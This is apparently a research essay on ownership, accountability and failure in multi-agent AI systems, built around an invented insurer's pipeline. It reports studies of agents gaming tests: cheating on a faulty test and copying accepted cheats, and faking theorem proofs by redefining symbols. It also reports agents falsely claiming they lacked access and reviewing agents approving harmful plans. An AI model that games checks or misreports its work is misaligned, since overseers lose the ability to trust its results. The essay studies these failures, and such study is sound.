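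About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent, meaning the same product, such as GitHub Copilot. This doesn't necessarily show an owner looking after its work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues observe that when a human owner leaves, a colleague who learned the code alongside them can take over. If an agent both writes and repairs the code, there may be no such person.

"Written by AI" may be too broad a category. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that, on several measures, quality differed more between agents than between agents and humans.

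People who don't know a project can now contribute to it more easily, and reviewers don't seem to be compensating. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, looked at contributors who had no surviving code in a project just before its first AI-assisted change. These newcomers submitted 67.5% of the changes that people made with AI, compared with 61.0% of those made without it. Of the newcomers' AI-assisted changes that projects accepted, 87% had received no comment or review from another person, compared with 23% for their ordinary changes. Projects accepted the AI-assisted changes in about four hours on average, and the ordinary ones in almost four days.

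Gao and colleagues suspect that many of these changes were easy ones. Under their cutoff, someone who joined later and wrote half the project would also still count as a newcomer. But if the pattern is real, it is the reverse of Greiler and colleagues' advice to review weakly owned code with particular care. These 2026 studies don't test whether diffuse ownership of AI-written code leads to more failures, so it is still a conjecture that the Microsoft finding applies to such code.

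### Owning the parts

Almost all of this evidence is about who owns individual binaries, directories or files. Oversight of linked agents also depends on who owns the interfaces between them, which can be unclear even when the individual parts have good ownership scores.

The Vista measures can miss gaps in oversight between agents. Suppose each of the insurer's five teams edits only its own agent, and nobody is responsible for checking what the document agent sends to the fraud agent. Ownership would still be very clear by these measures, because every edit to an agent comes from a single team. The insurer could improve its scores by forbidding teams to edit each other's agents, but that might make the gap worse.

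Suppose Bea, who works on the document agent, occasionally edits the fraud agent's instructions to explain a new field. She counts as a minor contributor, which makes the fraud agent look less well owned, even though she is the only person who maintains the connection between the two agents. Bird and colleagues related minor contributors to dependencies in a similar way, with a minor contributor to one component being a major contributor to another linked to it, according to Software Archeology @ RIT's *Week 8 Status* (2015), a university project's log. Some of the faults associated with weakly owned components may therefore be interface faults. Bird and colleagues suspected that a component without a clear point of contact would end up with "inconsistent interfaces", in a passage reproduced in Bacchelli's *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*.

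*Putting it All Together* (2009) comes closer to measuring the connections. For Vista and Eclipse, the researchers combined a network showing who had worked on each component with a network showing which components depend on each other. Predictions from the combined network were at least as good as those from earlier methods, with precision and recall as high as 85%, but they were predictions of which components would fail, not which interfaces. To find out whether unowned interfaces fail more often, researchers would need to know who had the duty and authority to check each interface and which failures began there, and an edit log contains neither.

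## Where do multi-agent AI systems go wrong?

A recording of agents' messages and actions can show what they do to each other while running, which an edit log can't. All the evidence below is about how the agents are organized, not how their builders are. It still matters for the transfer claim, because if nearly all failures began inside single agents, a company could oversee each agent separately and worry much less about the interfaces between them.

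### What 1,642 recorded runs contain

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,642 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did during a run, from seven frameworks for linking agents. The tasks covered programming, math and general problems. One framework, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents playing the executives, programmers and testers. The frameworks' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%.

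The researchers started without a list of failures. Six experts read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and noted whatever went wrong until further reading turned up nothing new. Three annotators then separately labeled 15 traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

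The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An OpenAI model, o1, then labeled the full collection. On a test sample it agreed with the human experts 94% of the time, but its kappa was 0.77, because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces and two annotators will often agree by chance. The model missed 23% of the failures the humans had marked, and the humans hadn't marked 17% of the failures it reported.

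| Category | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System design (44.2%)** | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognizing that the task is finished | 12.4% |
| | Ignoring the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier context | 2.8% |
| | Ignoring the agent's assigned role | 1.5% |
| **Between agents (32.35%)** | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 6.8% |
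| | Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding important information | 0.85% |
| **Verification (23.5%)** | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Not checking, or checking only partly | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

These are shares of all failures found, not of runs, since one run can contain several failures. An earlier version, based on more than 200 traces, gave the inter-agent share as 36.94%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes that figure.

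About a third of the failures are therefore classified as failures between agents, but the share could reasonably be anything from a tenth to a half, depending on what counts. The largest item in that category, an agent acting against its own reasoning, doesn't require a second agent. Only three of the six items clearly concern communication between agents, and they add up to 9.55% of failures. But a reviewing agent approving another agent's faulty work is arguably a failure between agents too. Adding both kinds of faulty checking to the whole inter-agent category gives 49.65%.

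In one of the traces, a phone agent didn't tell the supervising agent what username format a login system required, and the supervisor didn't ask. The logins kept failing, and the task failed too. This is similar to the blank amounts in the insurer's pipeline, except that a failed login is easy to see.

The shares also depend on which runs the researchers collected. Three frameworks (ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2) produced 83% of the traces, and frameworks fail in different ways. On the same set of programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer system-design and inter-agent failures than ChatDev, but about 1.56 times as many verification failures. The models used, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also far behind current ones, so the shares may well have changed.

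Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough, because changes to the system helped even when the model stayed the same. In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final decision raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%. People made both changes, so a failure between agents can start with a decision by their builders.

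### Mistakes that groups fail to correct

Agents can make a mistake and still finish the task correctly, so a list of failures doesn't show which ones matter most. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared groups of agents that succeeded with groups that didn't. The agents debated a question over several rounds, reading each other's answers and revising their own. The researchers built their list of errors from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. The table compares 500 debates that ended in a correct answer with debates that didn't, adjusting for differences in the mix of question sets.

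| Type of error | Correct debates | Incorrect debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus, such as agreeing too early | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery, such as ignoring a correction | 37% | 94% |

Individual reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, but the agents dealt with them differently. This suggests that interaction between agents matters more than the shares from Cemri and colleagues imply. But part of this contrast is almost true by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has nearly always failed to correct something. The coordination figures are less circular. The agents also ran on fairly small open models and debated one shared question, whereas agents in a pipeline do different jobs.

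Letting the agents search for evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, but increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct answer that only a minority of agents held.

### Are these the problems of any organization?

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the failures in the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues into the general problems of organizing, which any group with a goal has to solve, such as dividing up the work and getting information to whoever needs it. The paper reports that the failures fit almost perfectly and concludes that the problems are the same for machines as for people.

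The fit is weak evidence for the transfer claim, because categories meant to cover every possible organization will have room for nearly any failure. Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014) described organizing in terms of "universal underlying problems" and said they were aiming for conceptual clarity, not empirical validation. The taxonomy also has only 14 kinds of failure to sort, however many traces it summarizes. And it isn't independent of organization theory, since Cemri and colleagues drew on research about organizations to interpret their results.

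A better test would be to sort the failures of agents working alone, since a lone agent can also repeat steps or act against its own reasoning. If those failures fit the categories just as well, the fit would not be evidence of anything particular to groups. Researchers could also have several people sort the failures independently and report kappa, a measure of how well the sorters agree.

Even if human teams and AI agents have the same problems, they might need different solutions. The working paper leaves open which solutions are feasible for agents. Human teams that share a dependency can start meeting weekly, but two agents won't necessarily do better if they exchange more messages.

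### Two coding agents and one specification

The most direct way to measure the harm done by dividing work is to give the same job to one agent and to two. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori did this with 51 programming tasks, each of which was to write a class (a set of functions that share the same data). In the divided version, two agents each wrote half of the functions without communicating. Unlike the single agent, neither could see the code that sets up the shared data. One was told to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, which store each item under a key, so their halves wouldn't fit together if both followed their instructions.

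| What the agents received | One agent | Two agents | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 |
| Only the functions' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.3 |

The percentages are the average share of tests that the finished code passed. Less complete specifications lowered the scores of both arrangements by about the same amount, so the gap between one agent and two was still 30 percentage points even with the full specification.

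Some of the gap arose because the two agents couldn't see the setup code. To separate this from the loss caused by dividing the work, Chacón Sartori tested divided and undivided work, each with and without access to the setup code. The results here are averaged over the four levels of specification.

| | Setup code visible | Setup code hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| **Two agents** | 56.6% | 41.2% |

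Dividing the work between two agents lowered the score by 15.7 points when the setup code was visible and by 19.8 when it was hidden. Hiding the code lowered the score by 11.2 points for one agent and 15.3 for two. Missing information explains part of the gap, but two agents did worse than one even when both could see how the data was stored.

A third agent could repair the damage when it had the full specification. Its task was to combine both halves, which had been written from the barest specification. It scored 52.7% with only that specification and 88.9% with the full one, about the same as a single agent doing the whole job. Giving it a report of the conflicts between the two halves did not help when it had only the bare specification, and lowered its score by 6.6 points when it had the full one.

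*The Specification Gap* presents this as a case for better specifications. But the third agent also saw all of the code, so it may simply have rewritten the class. If so, the remedy was to put one agent with full information in charge of the whole, like the systems integrator for an aircraft engine. The conflict reports are a useful warning either way. Telling teams B and C that their agents disagree about blank amounts won't help much if nobody has decided what a blank means.

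Such conflicts probably arise less often in practice than in the experiment, which deliberately gave the agents opposite instructions. The experiment also used only two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, and the average gap was similar for both.

### Agents that could ask but don't

Those coding agents could not ask each other questions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could look each other up in a directory and send messages. It covers more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organization and had its own private documents and credentials. These agents also ran on much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

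Many agents leading a task contacted nobody. Whether they contacted anyone depended mostly on whether their instructions mentioned that another agent held the missing documents. In an antitrust case, the lead agent said it hadn't reviewed an expert's report because the report was "not provided", though another agent in the directory had it. Lead agents also often filed their work before the other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

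No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some repeated a calculation, but they accepted statements about documents and access without checking them. One agent said it had no access to web pages because its usual browsing tool was off, although it could still retrieve them through typed commands. Other agents may accept such a false report and stop trying. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless something outside the agents does the checking.

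They looked specifically for failures caused by the separation of agents, so their results don't show what share of all failures have this cause. The results do suggest that newer models haven't solved the problem. In the insurer's pipeline, the fraud agent might not question an amount that the document agent guessed.

### A team can behave worse than its members

The failures described so far are mostly errors. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied misbehavior in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics to a single agent and to a group of agents running the same model. One task was for a bank that wanted higher profits. Another was to set a hospital's treatment policy for sepsis, where treating fewer patients saves money but misses more cases.

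With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than the single agent at business and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. It refused more often, and refusals got perfect ethics scores, but the difference was still 2.27 points excluding refusals. An AI model did the scoring, though human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also preferred the single agent's.

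The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider ethics, while a single agent handled the whole problem. Second, agents who objected had little influence. In the consulting groups, others ignored their emails and then stopped including them. Shen and colleagues describe some of the review between agents as "the appearance of oversight without its substance". In one software project, for example, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

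The ethics gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on a 0-to-1 scale in the consulting tasks and almost disappeared in the sepsis task. It didn't shrink in a third type of task, recommending news articles. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap. A company therefore can't infer from tests of one agent how a group of agents will behave, or assume that the group will be worse.

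### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on misbehavior between agents. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Vaid told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

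Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Teams cheated even without a planted cheater: 33% of agents did so in the first round, when the record was still empty. This came from one sentence in the team instructions, rather than from being in a team. The sentence explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated. In a company, the person who writes such a sentence may not know that somebody else's test is faulty.

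Cheating teammates may be more common on some problems because those problems are easier to cheat on. Other experiments control for this by showing agents the same cheat and changing only its label. In one, 96% of agents copied the cheat when it was labeled as accepted, and 68% copied it when an added line said an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record where other agents could read it, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it still cheated.

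Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors without any labels. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating was only 12% after three rounds. But in a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

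These results don't hold for every model or situation. Fourteen of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna. The other OpenAI models that Vaid tested also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking may depend on the setting, since Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The cheating also didn't always last, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

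Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating has also started and spread by itself in a larger project. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent assigned to prove theorems that found it could make unproven statements trivially true by changing the meaning of their symbols. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The agents soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

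In both cases, cheating spread through a shared record that each agent had a good reason to read. A company that listed only the messages between its agents would miss this kind of interface.

### Should agents copy human org charts?

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) argues that capable agents do better without assigned roles, although a human company might respond to such problems with clearer roles and reporting lines. In one arrangement, a coordinating agent assigned roles to the others, which then worked in parallel. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat out. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the second arrangement scored 0.875 for quality, 14% higher than the first, which scored 0.767.

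In a smaller trial with a weaker model, agents that had complete freedom and all chose their roles at the same time scored 0.503, while agents that worked in a fixed order scored 0.724, 44% higher.

The 14% gain isn't purely from choosing roles, because the agents in the fixed order could also read more of each other's work. In a more direct comparison, free choice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by only 3.5% and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. All the scores also came from an AI judge. The results support showing agents finished work more than they support abolishing roles.

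Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, criticize human-style roles more sharply, calling the hierarchy in systems like ChatDev a "phantom bureaucracy". In their view, human hierarchies work because employees remember past decisions and can object to instructions that contradict those decisions. Agents usually lack this memory. If a user makes a vague request, the product manager agent may turn it into a detailed specification for something the user didn't want. The developer agent then builds it, and the testing agent confirms that it meets the specification.

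This example is imagined, and Wang and colleagues don't measure how often such cases occur. It is plausible because agents rarely check each other's claims. But the problem Wang and colleagues describe is mainly a lack of memory, and better records of past decisions might fix it without removing the roles.

On the other side, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, recommend borrowing from human organizations where the ideas suit machines. They count an organizational principle as constructive if it improves average performance over a set of tasks:

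E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

The evidence is mixed on whether human-style roles make a multi-agent system perform better than the organizing principle they replace. Clearer roles helped ChatDev, but Pitre and colleagues found no detectable effect of explicit roles. In their study, a hierarchy made groups switch answers less often but did not make them fail less. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organizations of agents and found that structure made little difference to the ethics gap.

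These tests mostly measure the quality of the agents' work, but roles may also help people understand and supervise that work. Wang and colleagues accept that human-style roles are useful for accountability. In one part of Dochkina's experiment, eight agents invented 5,006 different roles, and no company could appoint a person to answer for each one. The insurer could let its agents divide the work however they like, as long as a named person is still responsible for checking what they pass to each other.

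### One group of builders at a time

None of these researchers varied who built which agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues came closest, since their agents served different parties and used different software and models, but the same research group set up all of them. The opposite storage instructions in *The Specification Gap* represent developers with different habits, but they were part of a single design. Xian and colleagues note that agents from different providers may have different safety standards, but don't test what happens when such agents work together.

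The experiments with agents show that failures and misbehavior can arise between agents, but not that they arise more often where the teams that built the agents don't communicate. To test this, researchers would have to assign the agents in a pipeline to separate human teams, let only some pairs of teams talk, and compare what goes wrong at each interface.

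## Who builds the agents, and who owns the connections between them?

Team boundaries matter in practice only if companies divide their pipelines between teams. There is surprisingly little evidence on whether they do.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents and conducted 20 interview-based case studies, all between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot. They did not ask how many agents each system contains or which teams built them.

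They report that 59% of the deployed systems use more than one model, but this doesn't show how many use more than one agent. A single agent may send easy steps to a cheap model and hard steps to a better one, and five agents can all run on the same model. Also, only 22 people answered this question.

People who had worked on several systems also had to pick one to describe. An engineer on the insurer's team B might have described only the document agent, and the data would then omit its connection to the fraud agent.

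The main direct user was a person for 62 of the 67 deployed systems with an answer to that question. The other five mainly served other software, a category that includes other agents. The document agent would belong with those five, so agents that mainly serve other agents were probably rare in late 2025, at least as systems that someone would describe separately.

Of the 60 deployed systems for which this was reported, 68% took ten steps or fewer before a person had to step in, and 47% took four or fewer. Of the 31 respondents who described how they check quality, 74% used human review.

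This makes some oversight gaps less likely, depending on what the person sees. One case study describes a system that automates insurance approvals. It looks up the coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. Pan and colleagues note that its builders get feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses. In the invented insurer's pipeline, someone who reviews a payout and its fraud score wouldn't notice that the blank amounts had disappeared.

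Newer surveys suggest growth, but they don't settle the question either. KPMG (2026) reports that more than half of organizations are deploying agents, and that these increasingly coordinate work across functions. In a survey by Deloitte, only 15% of leaders said they had multi-agent systems working together at scale, and many of those used them for low-risk tasks. Techzine reports an average of 12 agents in companies with more than 1,000 employees, and a projected 20 by 2027. The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of agents:

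pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

Twelve agents form 66 pairs and 20 agents form 190. The average number of agents doesn't show how many of those pairs interact, and only pairs that interact have an interface.

The best sign that some companies divide agents along team lines comes from conference talks. For *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) gathered 234 talks by practitioners and analyzed the 138 that met their criteria. One strategy they found was matching agents to departments such as sales, HR or IT, but they don't report how many speakers described it. "HR agent" can also describe the agent's role among the other agents, and a central AI team may have built all of them.

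### Builders with fewer boundaries

In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organizations who build agents for software engineering. Five worked on applications, five on training models, two on infrastructure, and eight on agents for specific tasks. The study has no separate finding on how application, model and infrastructure teams communicate, although its sample seems well suited to the question. The interview guide covered team communication, but Lyu and colleagues dropped it as a separate category because it had little distinct material and overlapped with other topics.

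They did find that the boundaries between roles are shrinking. One interviewee trained the model, built the agent around it, and wrote both the front end and the back end. If one person builds both ends of a connection, they don't have to coordinate with anyone else about it, so unmatched interfaces would be less common.

But another interviewee said that engineers now let AI help them and "sometimes we no longer need to collaborate", which could have the opposite effect. Suppose an engineer on team C once had to ask team B how the document agent worked, and now an AI assistant explains the code instead. The engineer gets an answer faster, but team B never learns that someone on team C depends on the blanks. Lyu and colleagues also found that some project knowledge exists only in developers' heads, where an AI assistant can't retrieve it.

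Teams still have to coordinate with each other. One engineer listed "interfacing with the other team" among the slow parts of the job, which have become more visible now that writing code is quick. A separate team can also be responsible for testing. At one organization, a data science team ran the evaluations after every deployment. The people who change an agent's instructions may therefore not be the ones who find out what the change did.

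The model provider, a team outside the company, can also affect its agents. Interviewees said that providers' updates could change an agent's behavior even when its builders had changed nothing. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep older models running because newer ones can break their agents. If the insurer's five agents use an outside company's model, the insurer's grid needs another column for the provider, and probably none of the five teams regularly talks to the people who train the model.

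Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and all of them built tools for software engineering. An insurer is less likely to have people who can build a whole pipeline alone. Its fraud specialists and payment specialists will probably stay in separate departments even if each group finds programming easier.

### Who counts as the owner?

*Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey which found that companies split responsibility for agents' access to other systems between security, development, engineering and IT teams. Some reported no identifiable owner. In 43% of companies, agents used a shared or generic account, and in 31% they could act under a human user's identity. Many companies used more than one of these arrangements. Most couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, which makes it hard to find the responsible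 team after something goes wrong.

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for its 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* report, and only 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents. The leaders judged for themselves what counts as mature. Deloitte and KPMG both sell advice on AI governance, so they benefit if companies think their own governance is inadequate.

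The Executive Brief's *42% of leaders hide AI use* reports that 85% of IT professionals believe every agent has a named owner, but only 42% say ownership is clear. These figures seem the most relevant, but it would be unwise to rely on them because the original survey is hard to identify and the newsletter's headline gives the same 42% as the share of leaders who hide AI use.

These figures cover agents, not the connections between them. Even for a single agent, naming someone responsible may not resolve much. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that joined the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. They interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams. Some of the paper's authors had developed the agent, but a separate group of researchers ran the interviews.

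Each copy of the agent belonged to one team, and an administrator decided which files it could use by default, but it was unclear who directed the agent. One participant compared it to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing". Another objected to its private messages and couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them, although the agent could only start private conversations with people on an approved list. The administrator's authority to configure the agent didn't ensure that team members knew what they had agreed to.

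The agent could also make problems less visible. When it reacted to a request for help in a chat, colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing with the request, which one participant called a "bystander effect". If something similar happens in a pipeline, adding a checking agent might leave an interface *less* well supervised, because each team would assume that the agent was checking it. This is a guess based on one participant's account of a chat assistant, but a company could easily test it.

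### Responsibility that belongs to someone else

Engineers may also not see the connections between agents as their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022; final version 2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often regarded questions about responsible AI as outside their agency, capability or responsibility. The interviews took place before companies commonly used language-model agents.

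In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus blame modularity. Modular software lets an engineer use a component without knowing how it works. This makes large systems manageable, but it also makes it hard to know whether a component was built with biased data or what someone will later use it for. People who can't answer such questions find it harder to feel responsible for these problems. On this account, if team B ignored the fraud agent, it would be working as modular design encourages rather than being careless.

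Others have since used this idea widely. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes it as people taking responsibility only for the components they directly control. *No One to Blame* (2026) cites the interviews, among other work, for the claim that sharing responsibility between teams can dilute it until nobody is answerable. Ruster's literature review in *Responsible AI Practices* lists modularity and the supply-chain metaphor together as one of four common barriers to responsible AI. These works build on earlier research rather than repeating the interviews, so their agreement adds less support than it might seem to.

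*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, by Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, argues almost the reverse, that AI supply chains lack the modularity of conventional ones. Both claims could be true, because engineers may divide responsibility as though the parts were separate while the parts still affect each other. This is the same mistake as dividing the work too early, except that the company also divides the blame.

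*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company that uses an AI system may not know about a risk in it. A supplier may know of the risk but not disclose it, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only when the system is used. Confidentiality should matter less between two teams at the same insurer, but risks can still come from the way their agents interact. Team B could have disclosed everything it knew about the document agent without mentioning the blanks, because it didn't know they were important.

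### A working link may not prove that anyone talked

Conway took a working link between two parts as proof that their designers had talked. If agents can work with whatever text they receive, a working link is no longer good evidence that the designers talked, and unmatched interfaces, where they did not, should become more common.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company tries to link 100 pairs of agents, and the teams have discussed the link in 50 cases. With fixed formats, few of the undiscussed links would work by luck, but with free text, many links would seem to work whether or not the teams had discussed them.

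| Type of link | Works, teams talked | Works, teams didn't talk | Working links that teams discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 45 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 45/47 (96%) |
| Free text | 48 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 48/83 (58%) |

An outsider who saw a working link could be fairly sure that the teams had talked if formats were fixed, but with free text the chance that they had would be only a little over half. Switching to free text also raises the number of working but unmatched interfaces from 2 to 35, even though the teams talk exactly as much as before.

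Free text may also prevent the later conversation that a format error would have forced. A fixed format only partly solves this, as the insurer's blank amounts show. An amount field can still contain a valid number after team B changes what the number means.

In some designs, agents rather than people choose the connections. *Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which agents select each other and form temporary teams while they run. The agents may negotiate their interfaces in natural language, often without an explicit contract about what each one needs and supplies. Nobody could list these interfaces in advance, so a dependency grid would miss them. The paper proposes a way to engineer such systems and doesn't estimate how many companies have them.

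The argument also overstates how closely older systems matched the organizations that built them. Pratt & Whitney's teams didn't directly discuss 39% of the known interfaces in an aircraft engine, and programmers have long used public interfaces written by people they will never meet. Conway's "must" was always too strong, but nobody seems to have measured whether agents make exceptions much more common.

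### Protocols, platforms and single teams

Companies might not need to discuss every link if they have another way to coordinate, as open-source projects do with shared tools. Two common standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which sets out how agents connect to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which sets out how agents advertise what they can do and coordinate work. Teams that adopt them don't have to negotiate every technical detail.

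These standards probably prevent many simple failures, but team C can't learn from them alone that team B has started guessing amounts. Team B could add a field that marks each amount as read or guessed, but only if someone realized the difference mattered. Because a standard makes it easier for teams to connect agents without talking to each other, it could also increase the number of unmatched interfaces while making each one a bit safer.

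A shared platform might do more. Su and colleagues describe central control systems that enforce company-wide policies, route work and support audits. If the insurer had one, the team running it could see that the document agent had stopped sending blanks, and could perhaps pause the pipeline. But someone would still have to look and know what the missing blanks meant. Like team E, the platform team wouldn't own the interfaces unless checking them was part of its job.

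Perhaps the best objection to the carry-over argument, at least for now, is that a single team may build all the agents in many systems, in which case a theory about communication between teams predicts little. Reid and colleagues found no company that deliberately linked different agents across several business functions, and Lyu and colleagues found people who built whole pipelines themselves. Su and colleagues report that some practitioners start with very few agents and add more only when performance measurably improves.

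This objection will get weaker if companies connect their departments' existing agents. It also doesn't rule out unowned interfaces, since members of a single team can each assume that someone else is checking. Free text still seems likely to weaken the link between working connections and conversations, but it is unclear how many companies this affects today.

### Do agents copy the org chart?

Many practitioners are much more confident. According to tianpan.co's *Conway's Law for AI Systems* (2026), teams "almost always draw agent boundaries that match their team boundaries". The essay gives plausible examples, such as an online shop whose search, checkout and delivery teams each build an agent, but no data on how often this happens.

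A second essay, tianpan.co's *Conway's Law Comes for Your Agent Fleet*, reports a 1,445% rise in inquiries to the research firm Gartner about multi-agent systems. It also reports that organizations average 12 agents each and that about 40% of multi-agent pilots fail within six months of going into production. None of these figures compares a system with the organization that built it. The essay attributes a "striking number" of the failures to Conway's law, but it doesn't say how anyone established the cause.

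The same problem affects other versions of the claim. Forrester's *Conway's Law* asserts that systems mirror organizations and that AI agents amplify organizations' silos. *Your AI Agents Will Reflect Your Org Chart* (alchemisc, 2026) cites a report that more than 80% of workers use AI tools their employers haven't approved. This is evidence that companies' official lists of AI tools are incomplete, which matters for anyone who draws a dependency grid, but it doesn't show that agents mirror the organization.

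*Arbiter* (2026) comes closer because it starts from a real product. It reports contradictions in the written instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and says they read like the work of separate teams that didn't test their additions together. That may be right, but the paper infers the teams from the text and has no data on who wrote which part. One person could have written both halves of a contradiction several months apart. The paper can't test Conway's law, because it uses the law to guess what the organization looks like.

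The practitioners' claim is also different from the argument about free text. The consultancy BRG imagines a sales chatbot that can't access prices because the finance team owns the pricing system and isn't part of the project. The teams don't work together, so their systems don't connect, as Conway would expect. The result is a *missing* interface, which makes the chatbot less useful. If the argument about free text is right, the systems will connect anyway, and the result will be an *unmatched* interface.

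Within one company, each department might build its own agent, so that the agents match the org chart, and then link it to other agents without asking their owners. To find out whether this happens, a researcher would need to list the working links between a company's agents and ask the teams on both sides of each link whether they had discussed it before turning it on.

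## Why can nobody be responsible when every agent has an owner?

Suppose the insurer fixes its ownership records so that each of its five agents has a named manager. A claim could still go wrong in a way that no manager foresaw or could have stopped alone. Philosophers had two explanations for this kind of outcome long before companies linked language models together.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person did and could have known, instead of blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known little about the decision, or the government as a whole, which excuses every individual.

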